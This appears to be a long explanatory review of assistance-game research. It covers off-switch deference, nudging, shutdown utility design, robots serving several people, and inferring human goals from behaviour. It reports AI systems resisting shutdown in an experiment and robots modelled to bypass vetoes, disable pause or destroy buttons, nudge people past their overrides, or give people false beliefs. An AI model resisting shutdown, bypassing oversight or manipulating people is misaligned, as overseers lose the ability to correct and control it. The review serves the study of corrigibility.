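Her requests must also contain enough information for the robot to identify the best arm. If there are N arms and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, her requests must supply at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits. This bound is loose, and with two arms it requires no information. In simulations, though, strategies that revealed more about the best arm in the first five rounds tended to end with lower regret (a correlation of −0.82).

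The main simulations had four arms and 50 rounds. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each of several simulated learners, then compared it with a network trained to assist someone who already knew the best arm. The table shows how much each robot changed the human's total payoff from what she earned playing alone.

| How the human learns | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot thinks she already knows |
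|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Upper credible limit (a model of how people explore) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A win-stay-lose-shift learner paired with a robot that had the right model of her ended with a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with such a robot than alone, because the training only approximated the best robot. A robot that obeyed her would have avoided that loss. All of these humans are algorithms, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn differently.

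In another version, the robot decided each round whether to choose an arm itself or let the human choose. It learned to try arms at random first so that she could see their rewards, then to watch her choose for a while, and finally to take over. It let her choose only while it could still learn from her, much as the robot in the off-switch game defers only while it is uncertain enough.

#### Later versions

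*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) studies a recommender system that observes only whether a user accepts an item, not the reward she gets from it. It finds an unavoidable gap between this system's performance and what is possible when the system observes the rewards. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), the user's choices become reliable only for items similar to those she has already tried. A Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed β can't represent this, because the noise in her choices stays the same however much experience she gains.

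These models assume that her tastes are fixed and that she only has to discover them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence is settled before play begins, so the robot can't influence it. They proved that learning to assist has fundamental limits without this restriction. A robot that introduces her to new food, music or work could easily change her preferences, so those limits may apply to it.

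### A human whose plans fail

A person can also know what she wants and be bad at getting it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies a robot that tries to compensate for her limits. A centaur here is a human and an AI acting as one decision-maker. At each step the robot proposes an action, and she either allows it or overrides it with another. Each override takes effort, which lowers her payoff by c. The designer can also penalize the robot each time she overrides it.

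The human and the robot may disagree about how the world works or how much the future matters, so their payoffs may not be identical, as they would be in an assistance game. The robot starts with a range of possible models of the human and narrows it by watching what she overrides.

In the main example, she asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. She discounts the future hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + γt) of its full value to her. Suppose the doughnut is worth 4, the vegan meal is worth 10, and the restaurant is three steps past the shop. With γ = 7.5, the value in one of the simulations, 20 steps from the shop the meal seems about twice as good to her as the doughnut (0.058 against 0.026). One step away, the doughnut seems better (0.47 against 0.32), so she takes the wheel.

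The simulated human overrides the car when she thinks its next action would lose her more than c. She also assumes that from the following step on, the car will do whatever she would have done. When she was prone to temptation, the outcome depended on c:

- At 0.2 or below, she overrode the car whenever they disagreed, and she ended up at the doughnut shop.
- Between 0.21 and 0.4, the car first tried the direct route and she overrode it. It then learned to turn off early and take a detour two steps longer that avoided the shop. She let it, because two steps weren't worth the effort of overriding.
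- Above 0.4, the car drove straight past the shop and she didn't intervene.

In a second simulation, the human was too pessimistic about moving on a grid. Moves failed 10% of the time, but she believed that ordinary moves failed 55% of the time and diagonal moves always failed. The robot worked out her beliefs within about 10 of the 100 steps. It did better than she would have alone, and better than a robot that ignored her beliefs and kept provoking overrides. When the researchers swapped the two sets of beliefs, the robot learned from her overrides to perform about as well as she did.

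Nudging is harder when the players can't see the whole situation. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that can judge distant rocks accurately, but its operator thinks the sensor is poor. The rover could persuade her by measuring each rock many times, but that might take longer than driving to all of them.

#### What nudging does to deference

The robot in this model always gives the human a chance to override it, but only because the rules allow no other move. In the off-switch game, the robot could bypass the human, and the theorem showed that it had no incentive to. Çelikok and colleagues' results can't show whether their robot would keep the override if it had a choice, and a robot that loses payoff with every override would have an obvious reason to remove it.

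Nudging leaves her veto in place but makes her less likely to use it, since the robot looks for actions that she won't think worth stopping. This is welcome when the robot is right about the doughnut, but nudging works just as well when the robot is wrong. Small losses can also add up, because she judges each action separately and expects the robot to act well afterwards. If c is 0.3, she would allow ten actions in a row that each seem to lose her 0.25, for a total loss of 2.5.

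It's also unclear which of her wishes the robot should defer to. When she sets off for the restaurant, she would welcome a detour around the doughnut shop, but once she is outside the shop she would want to stop. The simulations score the trip without hyperbolic discounting, which favours the earlier wish. That seems fair for doughnuts, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and a robot that treats every reversal as a lapse would steer them away from those changes too.

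### Outcomes she cannot rank

Two outcomes are incomparable to someone if each is better in a way she cares about and she has no settled way to trade them off. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one outcome wouldn't decide the matter. It also differs from the limit of discernibility in the 2025 signalling-game paper, where the options were too similar for the human to tell apart.

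In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues use several utilities to represent a person who cannot rank what she wants. In one example, an option scores 9.10 on one utility and 8.88 on the other, while a second option scores 9.47 and 3.05. Neither option scores higher on both utilities, so she selects them both. A third option scores 7.25 and 1.79, lower than the other two on each utility, so she rejects it.

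People who collect preference data to train AI systems usually make the human pick one answer. Benavoli and colleagues show that this can make a rational person look error-prone. Suppose one job scores 10 for pay and 4 for free time, and another scores 4 and 10. If she has to choose, she puts some weight on pay and the rest on free time, but the split varies from day to day. If the weight on pay averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the better-paid job about 69% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will count the other 31% as mistakes, though they aren't. If it is also certain of that utility, it will never defer to her on this choice.

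To fix this, they let her say that she can't choose, and have the robot learn all of her utilities. They claim that if she is rational, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other move is better on every utility. This would already be weaker than the original theorem, because an undominated move need not be the one the robot prefers.

The claim also appears to be false for a robot that averages over its uncertainty. The model assumes that she keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better on every utility. Suppose a robot is considering moving her weekly shopping to a new supermarket, and scores her usual one at 0 for both price and quality. The new one is equally likely to score +10 on price and −1 on quality, or the reverse. She would refuse in either case, so deferring to her is worth 0 on both price and quality, while switching without asking is worth an average of 4.5 on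 each. The robot therefore switches without asking, even though it is certain she would say no.

The proof applies the original argument to each utility separately, as though deferring always gave her both the better price and the better quality, but no supermarket in the example offers both. The result holds if the robot compares its moves within each possible case without averaging across cases, but the paper's other results rely on averaging.

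### Neither blocking nor causing a shutdown

The same paper discusses the shutdown problem, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work well. He proved that this is difficult under six assumptions, which Thorstad sets out. Under them, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

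Benavoli and colleagues model shutdown as an assistance game. Each outcome has two parts, whether the robot is on or off and what happens with the task. The human tells the robot whether to shut down, and the robot can then keep the status quo, block the shutdown by staying on, cause one by switching itself off, or defer to her. They want blocking always to be worse than some alternative when she has asked for a shutdown, and causing one always to be worse than some alternative when she hasn't. They also want her preferences about the task not to depend on whether the robot is on, and her preferences about whether it is on not to depend on what happens with the task.

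The last requirement means the total utility is the sum of two values, one for being on or off and one for the task. Let A be the value of being on, B the value of being off, and d the largest difference the task can make.

1. For the robot never to block a shutdown she has asked for, B must be greater than A + d.
2. For it never to cause one she hasn't asked for, A must be greater than B + d.
3. Adding the two gives 0 > 2d, which is impossible because d can't be negative.

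A and B therefore have to change with her instruction. The robot can get a bonus larger than d for being in whichever state she asked for. Thorstad makes a similar point about his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it once told to.

No fixed bonus for obedience is large enough for every job. If a task can be worth up to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three tasks would need more than 30. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 5, so a good job and a bad one would get the same total. The strict ordering described earlier, with obedience ahead of the task, avoids both problems. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

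If the robot learns this ordering from examples that leave out what the person had asked for, it learns to prefer whichever state people preferred more often. A robot trained mostly on cases where people wanted it on would then try to stay on even when they wanted it off.

#### How much the proof covers

This result doesn't depend on incomparable outcomes, because the shutdown model gives the human a single utility. The robot complies because its designers made compliance more valuable than anything else. The model also fixes the human's instruction before the robot moves, so it can't show whether the robot would try to talk her out of giving it. Benavoli and colleagues add human error only to the task and assume that she never makes a mistake about shutdown, which restores one of the idealizations that the off-switch research had set out to remove.

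Strict priority is awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, since every trip carries some risk of killing someone. They consider a shutdown rule easier because the instruction is clear. But a robot with that rule would still give up any amount of useful work for a slightly better chance of complying.

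Telling a model to put shutdown first does not guarantee that it will. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 language models that their next step would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded) resisted at least 88% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate of resistance to 2%, but under the ordering in the proof it would never resist. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

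Thornley's own proposal gives the incomplete preferences to the robot. The robot would have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so no reason to resist shutdown to gain time. Thorstad objects that this makes the robot much less useful. In small simulated worlds, agents trained this way choose at random between short and long runs, even when they could collect far more of what they were built to collect in a long run.

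### Verdict

The assistive bandit models a human who is still learning what she wants. It has no off switch, so it does not test whether the robot would defer to her. She still benefits from the robot's help, but now only if the robot models how she learns and her requests reveal enough about what she has found. Even then, she can do only as well as the best learner, not as well as someone who knew what she wanted from the start.

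A human with planning limits can override every action and the robot cannot prevent this, so this setting does not test the robot's incentive to defer. She still benefits, but on the new condition that the robot's models of her and of the task are good enough and that overriding takes her enough effort for the robot's nudges to work.

**A human who cannot rank outcomes.** This model includes an off switch, and deference is **lost** if the robot compares average outcomes. The separate shutdown result is **kept under the new condition** that obedience has strict priority and the human never gives the wrong shutdown instruction. Whether she benefits is **not tested**, because her several utilities don't add up to a single payoff.

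None of the three models tests whether the robot has an incentive to hide information.

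## One robot serving several humans

A household robot works for everyone in the household. If one person wants the heating turned up and another wants it turned down, the robot can't satisfy both, however well it understands what they want. In every earlier game, the human was the robot's only principal, so the robot could share her payoff.

In 2020, Fickinger and colleagues wrote two papers about assistance games in which one robot serves several people, which they named multi-principal assistance games. Each person has a payoff function that only she knows, and the robot needs a rule for combining them, such as maximizing the sum of everyone's payoffs or the payoff of whoever does worst. Both papers mostly use the sum. In the first paper's main model, each person's payoffs for all the options add up to 1, so nobody gets extra influence just for having stronger feelings.

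The robot now aims to maximize the people's total payoff, while each person still cares about her own. If she can make the robot overestimate how much something matters to her, she may get more of it.

### Why the robot can't count on honesty

In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that almost every way of making a group decision can reward people for guessing how others will behave and adjusting their own behaviour to match. He called a procedure straightforward if each person always has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. If chance plays no part, the only straightforward procedures are those with two possible outcomes and those in which one person decides. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that involve chance. The straightforward ones are lotteries over the same two kinds, except that the person who decides may herself be choosing among lotteries.

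Gibbard's theorem, best known for its implications for voting, also applies to robots that learn from several people. Each person's behaviour acts as a ballot, and the robot's later actions are the result. This is true even if the robot is designed to infer what everyone wants, because its method is still a rule for turning their behaviour into an outcome.

### An office thermostat

In the first paper's "bandit apprentice" game, people first act for themselves, and the robot then tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. The robot sees which options they choose but not how much they enjoy them. A made-up example shows how someone could exploit this limit.

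Ana and Ben share an office in which a robot controls the heating. Each of them first spends some days there alone and chooses the temperature. They then share the office, and the robot chooses for both. It knows that there are three kinds of people, with these daily payoffs:

| | Cool | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cool | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Prefers mild | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Prefers warm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

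Ana prefers a mild temperature and Ben prefers a warm one. If each chooses their favourite when alone, the robot calculates totals of 0.3 for cool, 0.8 for mild and 0.9 for warm, so it makes the shared office warm. If Ana chooses cool instead, the robot concludes that she prefers cool. The totals become 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so it makes the office mild, as she wanted.

| Ana's choice when alone | Her payoff per day alone | Robot's choice | Her payoff per shared day | Ben's payoff per shared day |
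|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (honest) | 0.4 | Warm | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cool (misleading) | 0.3 | Mild | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If Ana pretends to like the cold, she loses 0.1 on each day she is alone and gains 0.1 on each day she shares with Ben. With 5 days alone and 20 shared, she gets 8 by being honest and 9.5 by misleading the robot. With 20 days alone and 5 shared, she gets 9.5 by being honest and 8 by misleading it. On each shared day, her pretending also loses Ben 0.2, so their combined total falls by 0.1.

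Her best choice also depends on what Ben prefers. She would do best to pretend to like warm if he preferred cool, and to be honest if he preferred mild too. So the robot's method isn't straightforward.

The robot could remove the temptation to misreport by always choosing the cooler of the two people's favourite temperatures. This works because each person has a single favourite and their payoff falls as the temperature moves away from it in either direction. However, the office would then be mild instead of warm, and the total payoff would be 0.1 below the best possible. Economists also use payments to make people bear the effects of their misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues rule out both solutions in their second paper, because preferences in real tasks often have several peaks and their model has no payments.

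### How hard it is to mislead the robot

The second paper shows that a computer can efficiently work out a useful lie for one common learning method, so the difficulty of finding one would not keep the robot safe. In this method, the robot pools everyone's behaviour and looks for a single reward function that reproduces the average. A person can therefore get closer to what they want by exaggerating their preference. For example, if a robot aimed for the average of two requested temperatures, and Ana wanted 20°C while Ben asked for 24°C, she could ask for 16°C to bring the average to 20°C.

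In the first paper's simulations on a small grid, one person did best by behaving honestly when the other person's preferences overlapped with hers, and by misleading the robot when the other person cared about something else entirely.

Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from users' tweets, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They could send it extreme messages without losing anything.

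### When lying costs too much

Ana's lie hurt her too, because she had to sit in a cold office. Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the result, not about the ballot they cast. If what someone shows the robot has real consequences for her, the theorem no longer rules out honesty. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people get a large enough share of their payoff through their own actions.

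Let w be the weight a person puts on her own phase relative to the robot's. Their condition for honesty follows from comparing the smallest possible loss from lying with the largest possible gain:

1. If she doesn't choose a favourite option for herself, she loses at least w times the gap between her best payoff and her next best.
2. The most she could gain in the robot's phase is M, the largest payoff anyone can get.
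3. So if w is greater than M divided by the smallest such gap among all the people, no lie can pay.

In the office, M is 0.6 and the smallest gap is 0.1, so the guarantee requires w to be above 6. Ana stops gaining from her lie at w = 1, because this robot never lets her gain more than 0.1. The guarantee's threshold is higher because it covers every rule the robot might use.

The calculation treats each phase as a single choice. In a longer task, someone might deviate once in her own phase and gain at every step of the robot's phase. The threshold should then rise with the number of steps, but the paper's condition doesn't reflect this.

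The first paper allows for people who mislead the robot only some of the time. If the robot goes by each person's most frequent choice, Ana can mislead it by pretending on only about half of her days alone. The office would need about 12 days alone for every shared day to guarantee honesty.

People are honest here if they choose one of their favourite options when acting for themselves. Above the threshold, no other choice can give a person a better result, whatever the others do, so people don't have to be public-spirited or know what the others want. The robot can still choose among more than two outcomes, and no single person decides which one it chooses.

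Real consequences also help below the threshold. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. A lie helps a voter only when the other two are split between her second and third choices. Voting honestly then creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, while switching to her second choice makes it win. If votes have no other consequences, a third of all possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie in that situation. If she also has to live with her own choice for as long as with the group's, the share falls to a ninth. (The first paper gives a ninth as the size of the reduction, which appears to be a slip, since the reduction is two-ninths.)

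The condition is hardest to meet when the robot is most useful. If w must exceed 6, the robot's phase must make up less than a seventh of what people care about. A robot that watches a family for a month and then runs the house for years would not come close to meeting that requirement.

Consequences can distort people's behaviour too. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been fine if it had learned from people's work accounts, where posting abuse has consequences. But people using work accounts also have a reason to hide honest opinions their boss would dislike. The mechanism works best when a person experiences the option she chose, as Ana does with the heating, and doesn't have to worry about how others will react to her choice.

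### What honest choices leave out

A robot may not learn enough even from honest choices. Suppose one person prefers a cool office and the other a warm one, with the payoffs in the table. A mild office is best for the pair, with a total payoff of 0.8, but neither person chooses it when alone. The office robot can find this compromise only because it already knows how much each kind of person likes a mild office.

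Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that watches several people for a while and then commits to one option can lose payoff in every later round, even if they are all honest and perfectly rational. The same kind of robot loses no payoff with one perfectly rational human, because it only needs to know which option she likes best.

One proposed mechanism reveals each person's whole ranking. People take turns choosing, but the robot carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. Since people prefer to get good things sooner, they work down their lists from the top. An option gets 1 point from each person who ranks it first, 1/2 point from each who ranks it second, 1/3 from each who ranks it third, and so on. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its points. With n options,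 the best possible total benefit to the people is at most √(n log n) times what this mechanism achieves on average, up to a constant factor.

For the pair in which one person prefers cool and the other warm, the mechanism earns about 0.66 on average. Following the favourite of a randomly chosen person, which Gibbard's theorem permits, earns 0.6. Both fall well short of the 0.8 earned by mild, the best compromise. Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, and mild gets the fewest points.

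### Shared AI agents in practice

A designer can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance whose wishes come first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models this kind of rule in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one task, a chief executive's order to halt a project overrides an engineer's request to continue it. A strict ranking is close to Gibbard's case in which one person decides. The person at the top therefore has little reason to mislead the model, but the others may get nothing when they disagree with her.

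The models followed instructions much less reliably when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. Yang and colleagues tested whether the models obeyed fixed priorities and left the harder question of weighing people's preferences to later work.

Another option is to give each person her own agent and let the agents coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with a single shared agent in 77 scenarios, using up to five models. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible outcome in three of the four settings. The separate agents could message one another.

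| Task | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Getting code merged before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents often failed because none of them took charge. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything about the shared computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

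A shared agent doesn't always have the advantage, though. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight manage the budget better than the shared agent. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 71% to 95%.

These simulated users also report their needs honestly. In the budget task, each describes the true importance of her jobs, whereas a real researcher competing for computing time has an obvious reason to call everything urgent. A shared agent that believed such claims would have the same weakness as the office robot. Paliskara and colleagues measured how well the group fared, but did not test whether agents accept shutdown.

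### Who gets to press the off switch

Neither of Fickinger and colleagues' papers includes an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main insights of their off-switch game to apply more widely, but their proof that the robot defers covers only the case of one human. Researchers have since added more robots, as in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, but kept a single human. Agrawal and colleagues' 2026 review of this research lists no version with several humans, so there seems to be no proof for that case.

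The following argument is only a sketch that extends the one-human game in the simplest way. Suppose a robot is considering an action that affects N people. Each person is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 20, independently of the others. Each knows only her own payoff and approves the action if she would gain. The robot maximizes the total payoff, so acting without asking is worth 5N on average.

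Whether the robot should ask before acting depends on which humans can stop it. The table shows the deference incentive Δ, which is negative when the robot prefers to act without asking.

| Who can stop the robot | 1 person affected | 3 people affected | 7 people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Anyone who objects | 10 | −3.8 | −33.4 |
| A majority | 10 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

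If the named person objects, she would lose 20 from the action, but the other six people affected would still gain 5 each on average. The expected total is therefore 10, and the robot does better by ignoring her. Letting any one person stop the action makes things worse, because in a large group somebody will nearly always object.

The robot prefers letting one person decide to acting alone only if the humans' total payoff from the action is negative on average in the cases where she would say no. This is always true with a single human, because her payoff is the total. It is also true if everyone always gains or loses together, or if the person deciding knows the total and decides by it. In the last case, the original proof applies unchanged because she plays the same role as the original ideal human.

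A majority vote works well in this example because everyone has a similar amount at stake. It works badly if two people would each lose 1 and a third would gain 100. The majority would stop the action, and a robot that knew these stakes would bypass the vote.

Gibbard's theorem is less of an obstacle here, because the off switch offers only two outcomes. In a single majority vote, nobody gains by voting against her own interest. But a yes or no vote doesn't show how much someone stands to gain or lose. If the robot asked for those amounts and acted on their sum, anyone who was slightly inconvenienced could stop it by claiming a huge loss. And if the robot used the votes to learn people's preferences for later decisions, they would again have reasons to mislead it.

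Nayebi proposes rewarding the robot directly for waiting for an answer, which would stop it from bypassing people. His model has only one overseer, so with several humans, designers would still have to decide whose answer counts.

### Giving people power without learning their goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, describe a robot that tries to keep everyone able to achieve a wide range of goals. The robot needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, but it forms no beliefs about which goals they actually have. People therefore have little reason to misstate their goals, although someone might still gain by seeming more helpless than she is.

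The robot's objective is built up in steps:

1. For each possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that a person would achieve it, giving less credit for later success.
2. It squares these values, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals, but only one at a time, has 3 bits of power.
3. It combines the power I of each person into a group score, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful.
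4. It combines these scores across time and possible futures, and favours actions that lead to higher values.

With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits of power each have a group score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the score is about −0.09, even though the total is still 4 bits. With ξ = 2, no gain to three others who started with one bit each can justify taking one person's last bit, a protection nobody has if the robot maximizes the sum of payoffs instead.

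Heitzig and Potham also studied a pause button and a button that destroys the robot, but with only one human. Their robot usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It usually leaves the pause button working, but may disable it if the human is likely to press it often. In one simulation, pausing the robot reduced the human's power from 100 bits to 90, and the robot kept the button working only if the chance of a press at each opportunity was below about one in eleven. This limit falls as the robot's help becomes more valuable.

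A robot of this kind that serves several humans might also refuse to let one person pause it because others rely on it. Heitzig and Potham did not analyse that case, but they suggest, without a formal proof, that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this made those people's goals easier to achieve.

One proposed compromise is for the robot to gradually learn which goals people really have and give those more weight. This could make the robot more useful, but people would again have a reason to mislead it about their goals.

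### Verdict

Deference is **not tested**, because nobody appears to have published an off-switch theorem for several humans. The sketch above suggests that the guarantee of deference would be lost if one person could veto actions that are good for the group.

When a robot serves several humans, it is no longer guaranteed to benefit each of them, because maximizing their total utility may mean choosing something bad for one person. The robot can also miss the highest total even when everyone honestly chooses her favourite option. Honesty remains each person's best strategy under the new condition that her own actions matter enough to her compared with the robot's.

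The robot's incentive to hide information is **not tested**, because the robots in Fickinger and colleagues' games can't change what people see.

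## Replacing the assumed human with a model learned from data

In every game so far, a researcher chose the rule behind the human's mistakes. The human might be Boltzmann-rational, greedy or easily tempted, and the robot did well only if it knew which rule applied. An alternative is to record what real people do and have a computer learn the rule, including mistakes that no researcher thought to specify. But the robot needs to know what people wanted, which recordings of their behavior don't show.

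### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning, although the building has a lift. She may want the exercise. She may prefer the lift but wrongly believe that it is always slow. Or she may not care and be following a habit. A robot that runs the building should hold the lift for her only in the second case. But all three explanations predict that she will take the stairs tomorrow, so watching her take them for another year won't help the robot choose between the explanations.

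Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if p(R) matches what the person does. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces that behaviour.

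In the proof, the robot already knows exactly what the human would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is just more behaviour to explain. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

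1. Any explanation that fits can be run to reproduce her behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Given a description of her behaviour, a few more lines of code produce three absurd explanations. In one, she wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly. In the third, she wants to avoid everything she does, and fails every time.
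3. These three are therefore among the shortest explanations that fit.
4. A realistic explanation also has to specify her biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways her when she judges a price. This probably makes it longer.
5. Even if the robot found the realistic explanation, reversing both the goal and the planner would give another of about the same length. In that one she wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it.

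The fourth step is an informal argument, and the others assume a programming language that doesn't make some explanations artificially short. But the fifth step alone is troubling, because a robot that chose the reversed explanation would work against her.

People often agree in their judgments of what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observation alone. A designer has to give a robot some assumptions of this kind, and the practical question is how few it needs.

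### Learning biases with a few assumptions

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) examined whether a robot could learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that models her as a good planner who makes random mistakes can't tell whether she underestimated the work. A robot that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

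Their robot assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also needs to assume either that the researchers already know what she wanted in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal. Without one of these assumptions, the robot couldn't tell someone pursuing a goal from someone trying to do the opposite and failing.

A neural network models the human's planning, taking a map and a reward function as input and outputting actions. If the human's rewards are known for some tasks, the researchers train the network on those tasks, freeze it, and search for the rewards that would make it reproduce her behaviour on other tasks. If no rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

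The experiments used 12 simulated agents in place of people, each moving around small grids. Six were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation (with or without foreseeing it), and the other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the goal the method inferred. They also measured how often the method predicted the agent's next action after they moved the walls. The table gives averages over all 12 agents.

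| Method | Possible reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume she is optimal | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume she is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn her planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn planner and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% | 69% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The last row matters more for safety, because the method that predicted actions best learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since the data did not determine which part of the behaviour came from the goal and which from the planner.

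Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the goals inferred for an optimal agent yielded 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two successful learning methods. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

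Their full results are more favorable to learning than that. The exact planner earned only 8.7% when the agent was Boltzmann-rational, while both learning methods earned about 91%. The exact planner did better with agents that made consistent errors or none, and the learning methods did better with several of the noisy agents. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle course between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists already know.

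A robot that understands a person's bias can learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person backs away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the robot learns nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference, but only if the robot knows she is an optimist.

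### How far a small error can distort the goal

Even a good learned model will be slightly wrong. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred goal, designers could simply keep improving the model.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the usual models of human behaviour tolerate. A robot that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none. If it assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour and is wrong, it still learns which behaviour is best for the human, provided that she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. It also ranks all other behaviours correctly only if its sole error is in the value of β, the rationality parameter.

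These results apply when the inferred reward must be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allowed for approximate answers by measuring the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all ways of behaving in the same order. The results were no more encouraging, because under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two people can behave almost identically and still have nearly opposite goals.

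Suppose flat A is worth 10 more to a person than flat B, but she is so unreliable that β is 0.001. She picks A 50.25% of the time, and would pick it 49.75% of the time if B were worth 10 more instead. If the robot's model leaves out even a slight tendency to pick whichever flat is listed first, that omission can reverse the robot's inference about which flat she values more.

The robot also needs to know how much the human discounts the future. Suppose she can lend 1,000 and get 1,010.10 back a year later. If she values a reward next year at 0.99 of the same reward now, she is indifferent, and lends half the time. A robot that assumes 0.98 calculates that lending loses her about 10, so it concludes that she must get about 10 worth of pleasure from the act of lending. For a loan of a million, it would infer about 10,000 worth of pleasure. Skalse and Abate proved that any error, however small,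 in the robot's estimate of the discount rate or in its model of how her actions affect the world can put the inferred goal at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

#### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already found both a bad case and a good one. In the bad case, actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. The human behaves almost exactly as the robot expects, except that she is irrationally drawn to the pressures the robot happened to record. The robot's error in inferring her goal can then be more than half the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because her bias would have to match the recorded data so exactly.

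In the good case, the goal is a set of numbers θ, and the robot's estimate of it is θ̂. On average over the data she might produce,

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

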